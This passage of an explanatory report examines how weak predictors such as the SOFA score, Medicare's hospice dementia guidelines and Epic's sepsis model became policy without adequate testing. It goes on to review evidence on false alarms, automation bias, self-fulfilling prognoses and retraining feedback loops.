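Hospitals, insurers and governments sometimes act on a predictor before anyone has tested it on the patients in question, as three American cases show. The first is an organ-failure score in plans for rationing ventilators, and the second is a checklist for deciding whether people with dementia qualify for hospice. Both are simple rules rather than machine learning, but they show how a weak predictor becomes policy. The third is Epic's sepsis model, which predicts sepsis rather than death but is the best documented weak machine-learning tool in wide use.

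### SOFA and the rationing of ventilators

When COVID-19 threatened to fill American intensive care units in 2020, states and hospitals wrote or updated their crisis standards of care, which are plans for rationing treatment in an emergency. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, explain that all such plans in the US replace first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive. Most plans estimated survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). A survey found 26 triage policies in US hospitals, 20 of which used SOFA, according to Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021).

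SOFA scores the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain from 0 to 4 each, for a total between 0 and 24. A higher total means worse organ failure. The score was designed for sepsis and does not include age. The plans sorted patients into priority tiers by their totals, but three systems that other states widely imitated used different cutoffs.

| System developed in | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
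|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0–7 | 12 or more |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 would have been in the first tier in New York and Maryland but in the second in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also took long-term illnesses into account.

There was a reasonable case for using SOFA in ordinary intensive care. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.735 for SOFA among eICU patients without COVID-19, against 0.628 for age alone. SOFA also had a higher net benefit than age at every threshold above 5%. But in early 2020 nobody could know whether SOFA would also outperform age in COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator.

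Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the SOFA score on 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia in 18 intensive care units in the south-western US, and published the result in *JAMA* in early 2021. All the patients had received oxygen for at least four hours before doctors put in a breathing tube. The scores used each patient's worst measurements from the 48 hours before intubation because a triage team would have had to decide at that point, according to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*. About 60% of the patients died or went to hospice. The AUROC was 0.59 for SOFA (95% interval 0.55 to 0.63) and 0.66 for age (0.62 to 0.70).

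Suppose two such patients need the last ventilator, and one would survive on it while the other would not. Choosing the patient with the lower SOFA score would pick the survivor about 59 times in 100, and choosing the younger patient would do so 66 times. Raschke and colleagues used age as a baseline and did not propose it as a rule for allocating ventilators. Age is also a weak predictor, and many people would object to rationing by age however accurate it was.

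SOFA did badly largely because these patients were so alike. All of them had failing lungs, and 83.5% scored 3 or 4 points for lung function, while more than 90% scored at most 1 point each for circulation, the liver and clotting. The middle half of the patients had total scores between 4 and 8, so at least three quarters scored 8 or less and would have been in the top tier under the Maryland cut-offs, where the score could no longer separate them.

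*SOFA score performs worse than age* reports a similar result for intensive-care patients in a second COVID-19 group, with an AUROC of 0.562 for SOFA, whose interval includes 0.5, and 0.698 for age. In contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 for SOFA in 320 COVID-19 patients with severe breathing difficulty at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them needed a breathing tube, though, so the group was much more mixed than Raschke's. Everyone who scored below 2 survived and everyone who scored above 11 died. Badly failing lungs alone add 3 or 4 points, so patients who scored below 2 would rarely have been competing for a ventilator.

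#### The same score, different risks

Miller and colleagues asked whether Black and White patients with the same SOFA score had the same risk of death. They used 111,885 intensive-care stays from eICU, 16,688 of them by Black patients. The median score was 4 in both groups, but in the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The gap was also about one percentage point in the top tiers of the other two systems. Most differences in the lower tiers were small enough to be chance.

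SOFA therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death. This is probably partly because SOFA rates the kidneys by blood creatinine, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. Age may be another reason, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average and SOFA does not include age. When the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

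To estimate the effect on rationing, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients until those eligible for treatment had the same death rate as eligible White patients. This made 2,601 more stays by Black patients (15.6% of their stays) eligible in a severe shortage, with beds only for the top tier, and 379 more (2.3%) eligible in a mild shortage.

Miller's team ran simulations on records from 2014 and 2015, and everyone in Raschke's study received a ventilator, so neither team measured how many people a plan had turned away. Miller and colleagues called for revised guidelines, and Raschke and colleagues called for a score based on factors that predict death in ventilated COVID-19 patients. SOFA-2, a revised score published in 2025, still adds up points for six organ systems and leaves out age.

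### The hospice guidelines for dementia

Hospice care aims to comfort patients rather than cure them. Medicare pays for it when a doctor certifies that the patient has six months or less to live if the illness runs its normal course. This is hard to predict in advanced dementia. In the 1990s the National Hospice Organization, a trade body, wrote guidelines to help with predictions for dementia and other illnesses besides cancer. The second edition came out in 1996, and the National Academies reprinted part of it.

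The guidelines were voluntary, but *Non-cancer guidelines resurface in review* (1997) describes an effort to turn them into model policies for the contractors who review Medicare claims. Federal auditors had concluded that several hospices owed Medicare millions of dollars for patients who should not have qualified. Hospices complained that the model policies would make the guidelines more rigid than intended. According to *Non-cancer admission policies revised*, the contractors' medical directors then loosened some of the criteria. The hospice organisation also sought foundation money for research on the guidelines, which by then were about to become payment rules.

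The dementia criteria rely on the Functional Assessment Staging (FAST) scale, which divides the loss of abilities in Alzheimer's disease into 16 steps. People at stage 7 first lose almost all speech, then the ability to walk, and later the ability to sit up or smile. Under National Government Services' *Hospice* (2015), one contractor's rule, patients should be at stage 7, incontinent, and unable to walk, dress or bathe without help. They should also have had one of six complications in the past year, such as a blood infection, pneumonia from inhaled food or several deep pressure ulcers.

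#### Two tests in nursing homes

In 2004, *Estimating prognosis for nursing home residents with advanced dementia* reported an AUROC of 0.51 for predicting death within six months from FAST stage 7c, the step at which a person can no longer walk. A score that added up 12 items from nursing-home records reached 0.64 when reduced to a yes-or-no cutoff, as stage 7c is, and 0.70 when the researchers used its full range.

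Susan Mitchell and colleagues then tested the whole guideline, including complications, in *Prediction of 6-month survival of nursing home residents with advanced dementia* (2010). They followed 606 residents of 21 Boston nursing homes for six months, during which 111 (18.3%) died. They compared the guideline with the Advanced Dementia Prognostic Tool (ADEPT), which was built from a nationwide database of residents with advanced dementia (Medical Xpress, 2010).

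| Rule | AUROC | Deaths identified | Survivors correctly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospice guideline | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 20% | 89% |
| ADEPT, cut-off of 13.5 | 0.58 (0.54–0.63) | 27% | 89% |
| ADEPT, full range of scores | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | – | – |

The guideline identified about 22 of the 111 people who died. The study reports that 65 residents met it, but the percentages in the table imply about 76. Either way, between 29% and 34% of those who qualified died within six months, and the rest outlived the prognosis that qualified them.

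ADEPT scored 0.67 and the guideline 0.55, but this gap overstates ADEPT's advantage because the guideline gives only a yes-or-no result. When the researchers applied a cut-off to ADEPT as well, it scored 0.58 and identified about eight more of the deaths than the guideline did. A payment rule needs a cut-off, so replacing the guideline with ADEPT would have improved Medicare's decisions only slightly.

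National Government Services aims to cover patients who are more likely than not to die within six months, which implies a decision threshold of 50%. The guideline's positive predictive value is only about a third, so at that threshold its net benefit is negative, and Medicare would have done better to admit none of these residents. But a patient who enters hospice too early loses much less than one who never gets there, so a lower threshold seems more sensible. At thresholds below about 17%, admitting every resident would have been better than following the guideline. The guideline is better than admitting everyone or no one only at thresholds between roughly 17% and 30%.

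Unlike supporters of either score, Mitchell and colleagues recommended that residents' goals, rather than estimated life expectancy, guide their care.

#### Do the guidelines still stand?

In 2019, two contractors that between them covered hospice claims in 35 states revised their rules without setting an end date. Palmetto GBA's *Hospice Alzheimer's Disease & Related Disorders* (2015) calls for FAST stage 7 or beyond plus a second condition, such as heart disease or pressure ulcers, that makes death within six months likely. Its evidence sections read "N/A" because the law requires them to be filled in only for new or stricter rules. Its bibliography of seven works includes neither of the two nursing-home tests.

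Hospices also still follow the scale. Hospice NW's *Dementia Guidelines with Appendix* (2026) states that patients at FAST stage 7A, an earlier stage than the one used in either test, are generally eligible for hospice. The same document includes Mitchell's 12-item risk score.

Patients can still qualify without meeting the criteria if their records support a six-month prognosis, according to National Government Services, although reviewers give the criteria "great weight". If a hospice appeals against a refusal to pay, the judge can depart from the contractor's rule but has to explain why, according to a Medicare Appeals Council decision from HHS, the US health department. Some of the 89 residents whom the guideline missed could therefore still have qualified, but their hospices would have had to make a case for each of them.

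People who live longer than expected can also lose their place in hospice. Contractors expect a hospice to consider discharging a patient who improves so much that the six-month prognosis no longer holds, though the patient can return after a decline. *My Husband Was Kicked Out of Hospice for Dying Too Slowly* (Clark, 2026) reports that about one in 16 hospice patients loses eligibility after improving. That figure covers all diagnoses, and the rate may be different for patients with dementia.

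### The Epic Sepsis Model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, guidelines strongly recommend screening for it, and US health agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. In 2018 Epic met this demand with a model built into the record software hospitals already had. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler machine-learning methods, and reports that hundreds of hospitals used it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

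The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2021. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63 (0.62 to 0.64). With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

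The model did better than chance, catching 33% of sepsis cases with alerts on 18% of hospital stays. But 88% of its alerts were for patients without sepsis. Staff were already treating most of the 843 patients it caught, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. A hospital acting on every alert would therefore have checked 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have sped up. The researchers warned of alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false.

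#### The argument over what counts as sepsis

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because the two groups measured different things. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) reports the explanation of Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted.

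Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, but objected that Epic had built the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who had just begun to suspect sepsis could raise the patient's score by ordering antibiotics. Because this resembles label leakage, Michigan's definition is better for judging an early warning.

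The old model's performance also varied from place to place, so the definition isn't the whole explanation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so it may have been weakest in the hospitals that needed it most. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

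#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of boosted decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. It also has a new target, the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score.

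Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, and calculated the old model's scores in the background for the same patients. Two of the researchers, Wong and Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study that criticized the old model. The results below use the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | AUROC, new model | Share of alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases left out of the test | Median stay without sepsis |
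|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 0.7 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 1.0 days |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 0.2 days |

The new model beat the old one at all four sites. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when it had to predict sepsis by the first sign that a clinician suspected it, so it no longer depends on doctors having acted first.

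Some features of the study make the model look slightly better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour to a patient without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that gap. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share of sepsis the model caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The two highest AUROCs also come from the sites where the typical patient without sepsis stayed only about five hours. Many of those patients were probably emergency patients who were never very ill, which makes them easy to rank below someone with sepsis.

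The researchers also tested the model after it had gone live. Their definition counts sepsis only if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help make its own prediction correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the model went live, which suggests that this effect was small. The definition also leaves out untreated sepsis.

At the cut-off that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the alerts were false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's could miss far more patients or raise far more alarms than it expected. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

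Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How weak scores gained authority

Triage teams had to rank patients, Medicare's contractors needed grounds for refusing claims, and hospitals had to screen for sepsis, all before anyone had a good rule for doing so. That explains why they adopted something, but their reasons for not testing it differ. States could not have tested SOFA on COVID-19 patients before there were any, and Raschke's result came within about a year. The full dementia guideline went untested for 14 years. Epic's customers could have checked the old model on records they already held, as the Michigan team did, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally.

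Comparison with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem early. Age was on every patient's chart, and Raschke and colleagues needed only one extra calculation to compare against it. For dementia, the fair comparison was with admitting every resident or none, which needs no new score, and for sepsis it was with what doctors were already doing. Even the 2026 study compared the new model with bedside scores only by citing other research, so it can't show how much the software adds to a nurse with a short checklist at the same hospital.

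These scores gained authority for reasons that did not show they could rank the patients they were used on. SOFA had a good record in other patients, and its points looked objective at a time when hospitals feared accusations of favouritism. Hospices that ignored the dementia guideline risked losing money under the payment system. Epic's model came with the vendor's own accuracy figures and ran inside software that staff used all day.

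The argument that someone has to choose between patients has some force for ventilators but is much weaker for hospice. When ventilators are short, defenders of such rules can fairly argue that an explicit rule at 0.59 is better than a doctor's unspoken preferences. But a lottery is also an explicit rule, and it would not have pushed Black patients down the queue because of their creatinine. In hospice, residents with dementia don't compete for a fixed number of places, and Medicare could pay for comfort care based on need and the patient's wishes, without predicting a date of death.

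## How acting on a weak prediction can harm patients

A mortality model affects a patient only through what staff do, or stop doing, because of its score. A wrongly high score can waste staff time or lead staff to believe that treatment is pointless, and a wrongly low one can delay help. Harm from withheld treatment is the hardest to notice, because the patient's death makes the score look right.

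### False alarms

In the earlier hospital example, the near-chance rule flags 1,010 of 10,000 admissions, and 40 of the flagged patients die. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each flag, the flags take about 168 hours of nursing time, or 4.2 hours for each flagged patient who dies. A rule with an AUROC of 0.80 and the same number of false alarms takes 1.3 hours for each flagged patient who dies.

Staff would otherwise spend those hours caring for other patients, including the 260 who die without being flagged. The loss is hard to measure because hospitals don't record what a nurse would have noticed elsewhere in those ten minutes. Repeated false alarms can also cause the alert fatigue that researchers feared with the Epic Sepsis Model.

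### False reassurance

When a prediction rule barely beats chance, the patients it doesn't flag are only slightly less likely to die than the average patient. A low score should therefore not change their care, but clinicians may still be reassured by it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested how misleading risk figures affected 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a cancer risk that either fitted the findings or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. In the cancer cases, the ten junior residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the risk fitted the findings, but 48% of the time when it was falsely low. The ten senior residents did equally well with accurate and misleading figures, though ten people are too few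 to show that experience protects everyone.

An overfitted near-chance model could mislead someone this badly because some of the low risks it predicts are far too low, but a calibrated one hardly could.

A model can also give false reassurance when it relies on a sign that has little to do with the illness. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for death in hospital, trained on MIMIC-III, in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. If the pattern of visits changed, the model might estimate a lower risk for a dying patient than before, and staff might act too slowly.

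### Following wrong advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (written patient cases) about people with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause.

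The clinicians first judged two cases alone, with 73.0% accuracy. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

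| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. At those rates, a tool without heatmaps would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were as bad as the biased model's.

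The heatmaps sometimes pointed to plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians' 2.3-point improvement with them could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations may be more useful to developers inspecting a model before it goes live, since that kind of inspection revealed the reliance on priests' visits.

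#### Replications

The same group repeated the experiment with 259 clinicians in nine states (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). For conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when shown its wrong predictions. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55% and missed treatment from 31% to 41%.

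The researchers also tested a possible remedy, in which the software hides predictions that are probably wrong and displays a message deferring to the clinician. Accuracy recovered only to 55%. Unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although the researchers had told them not to. The software had access to the correct diagnoses, so a real filter would probably do worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that hiding a mortality model's doubtful scores will restore the judgement its doctors would have had without the model.

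An independent trial in Pakistan tested a chatbot rather than a specialised model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. After adjustment, the group given the errors scored 14.0 points lower (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

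Warnings can recover some of the loss. In a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some doctors saw a newer ChatGPT model's usual accuracy and a traffic light beside each piece of its advice. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The researchers had planted the errors in this trial, so the light may work less well for mistakes that all the models make.

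Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

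The effect can also be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. They switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The rate is low partly because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, and perhaps also because the experts made their own estimates first.

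Some of this deference has little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label.

#### What vignettes cannot show

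A vignette experiment isolates the effect of the advice because the researchers know the right answer and randomly assign which clinicians see which advice. But the clinicians have no patient to examine and face no consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so clinicians treating real patients could do better or worse than those in the experiment.

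The errors in these experiments were also unusually frequent. Half of the AI-assisted cases in the 2023 experiment used a biased model. A hospital's tool might be wrong less often, but in ways nobody planned. A 20-minute survey can't show whether clinicians learn over several months to distrust a poor tool or stop checking a good one. Most of the experiments also concern diagnosis, which a clinician can check against other evidence, but there is no equivalent way to check a 30% risk of death in an individual patient.

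Vignettes measure decisions, not patient outcomes. *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* acknowledges that predictions about written cases may not match those about real patients, but cites earlier research in which vignettes were a valid measure of the care doctors delivered.

### Do clinicians ignore poor advice?

The main objection to these findings is that experienced staff recognise and disregard bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each chose drug and fluid doses for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were deliberately dangerous.

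The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion count as stopping them. This is better than the vignettes would suggest, but the doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool on live patients. A wrong mortality score is harder to spot than an extreme dose, because a predicted risk of 10% looks plausible even when the true risk is 40%.

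The doctors' caution would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Clinicians can respond to advice in ways between accepting and rejecting it. Healthcare in Europe reports that in a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, some ignored the AI, while others relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it.

Even predictions that improve doctors' forecasts may not change the care they recommend. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 cancer doctors vignettes of advanced lung cancer, then added a hypothetical machine-learning survival estimate. With the estimate, the doctors' forecasts agreed with an established prognostic index 20.9 percentage points more often. But they recommended palliative care and conversations about future care about as often as before, with changes of 0.7%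 and 1.3%. Perhaps they had already recommended these to the patients they thought needed them.

Net benefit gives a rough estimate of the effect of ignoring alerts. The calibrated model described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.80, had a net benefit of +92 per 10,000 admissions. If staff dismiss nine in ten of its alerts at random, that falls to about +9. The near-chance quota rule improves from −11 to about −1. Ignoring alerts therefore limits the harm from a bad tool, but dismissing them still takes staff time, and staff can get into the habit of ignoring alerts from a good tool too. Staff also don't ignore every poor alert. Imperial College London's *Impact and safety of AI in decision making in the ICU* cites earlier research in which staff often ignored alerts, and other research in which alerts changed their behaviour and patients did worse.

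Clinicians also have less freedom to ignore a score that forms part of a protocol, as SOFA did in the plans for rationing ventilators.

### Treatment withheld because a score predicts death

Doctors may withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome because it is scarce, burdensome or apparently futile. If the treatment would have saved a patient, the prediction helps to cause that patient's death. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out when this can happen without lowering the model's AUROC.

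One example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. A hospital uses tumour growth to predict survival and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Their survival gets worse, and the model then separates the two groups better than before.

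In the formal version, each patient has one yes-or-no feature x, and the model f(x) predicts the chance of survival. Doctors treat a patient only if this chance is above a threshold λ:

treat if f(x) > λ, and withhold treatment if f(x) ≤ λ.

The model is harmful to a group if fewer of its members survive under this rule than under the old policy. It is self-fulfilling if

AUROC after deployment ≥ AUROC before deployment.

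#### A worked example

Suppose a hospital treats all 1,000 of its patients with a severe illness, and half of them have an abnormal scan. With treatment, 30% of patients with a normal scan and 40% of those with an abnormal scan die. Without treatment, 70% of those with an abnormal scan would die.

The hospital then imports a model from a place where doctors did not treat patients with abnormal scans. The model predicts a 30% risk of death for a normal scan and 70% for an abnormal one. The hospital's doctors begin to withhold treatment from anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

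| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld after an abnormal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 500 with a normal scan | 150 | 150 |
| Deaths among 500 with an abnormal scan | 200 | 350 |
| Death rate predicted for an abnormal scan | 70% | 70% |
| Death rate observed for an abnormal scan | 40% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The model causes 150 extra deaths. Its AUROC rises from near chance to 0.70, which is "acceptable" on the Hosmer textbook's scale, and it becomes perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who saw only records from after the launch would find nothing wrong.

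#### The conditions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model makes treatment depend on the feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that some patients in each group live and some die. Under these assumptions, if doctors then treat only the patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both groups, the AUROC cannot fall. The model does harm if doctors using it stop treating a group that was benefiting.

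van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that none of this depends on the model's AUROC before launch, so a strong model can be a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy just as a weak one can. With a weak model, though, the patients who lose treatment are not much sicker than the rest. In the example, 300 of the 500 people with an abnormal scan survived when they were treated.

Checking calibration gives more warning, if the hospital does it at the right time. The researchers prove that a model calibrated both before and after launch cannot have changed any group's death rate. Either doctors made the same decisions as before, or their decisions changed only where the treatment made no difference. The imported model looked calibrated after launch only because it had been badly calibrated before, which a test on the hospital's own records would have revealed.

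If the hospital had instead used a calibrated model that predicted risks of 30% and 40%, and had withheld treatment above 35%, the same 150 extra people would have died. But monitoring would have shown that 70% of patients with abnormal scans died, when the model had predicted 40%. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to the new death rate, it would remove the only warning sign and the harm would continue.

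#### Reading a change in AUROC

Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that what a change in AUROC means depends on the old treatment policy and on which patients doctors now treat.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients at low risk | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
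| Everyone treated | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row resembles an ordinary alarm that prompts extra treatment. If the treatment works, more of the patients the model flags as high-risk survive, which lowers its AUROC. A model that is helping patients could therefore have a near-chance AUROC after launch, and withdrawing it on that evidence would harm them.

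Real hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, because doctors were usually already treating some patients and not others, and most models have many inputs. The researchers leave those cases to future work. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

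#### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors' own forecasts already carry this risk. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors and families may agree to withdraw life support if recovery looks unlikely. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that if the forecast was wrong, the patient's death prevents anyone from finding out.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 comatose patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts judged that 913 of the 1,431 (63.8%) had some chance of recovery. Not all 913 would necessarily have recovered, since the chance could have been small and the experts' judgement is itself a forecast. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in another hospital cohort, doctors limited treatment early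 in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

There is also evidence that careful forecasts can be right. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that combined several tests and usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis and left hospital still unconscious, and none of them recovered unexpectedly during long-term follow-up. This check is imperfect because families and doctors did not choose these patients at random. It supports a cautious procedure that uses several tests, but does not support withdrawing treatment on a single weak score.

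### How a model's use changes later data

Acting on predictions also changes the records that developers use to train later models. Suppose a model flags a patient with falling blood pressure, and treatment saves the patient. The record now links a dangerous reading with survival. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous the reading is without treatment. When clinicians withhold treatment, the records instead make some patients look less treatable than they are.

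In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated clinicians acting on model predictions, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They fixed sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags, at 90%. In the first two scenarios, they measured the change in specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

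| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once on the new records | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then develops a mortality model | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Losing specificity could cause many more false alarms. Suppose a mortality model correctly leaves 70% of 9,700 survivors unflagged and raises 2,910 false alarms. If it loses 9% of that specificity, it raises about 3,500 false alarms, and if it loses 39%, about 5,600. The second scenario shows that a mortality model can perform worse even if no hospital has used one before, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths.

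These losses are simulated, and a hospital rarely knows in advance how often its staff will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. Vaid and colleagues simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. They found no method of updating models that worked in every situation. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced a patient's care. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients affected. Developers could then treat those patients' records separately when training the next model.

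Regular retraining, a common remedy for declining performance, can therefore make a model worse. Monitoring only the AUROC may also miss the decline. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four deployed clinical AI systems in which calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than discrimination.

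## Trials and before-and-after studies of predictions in live care

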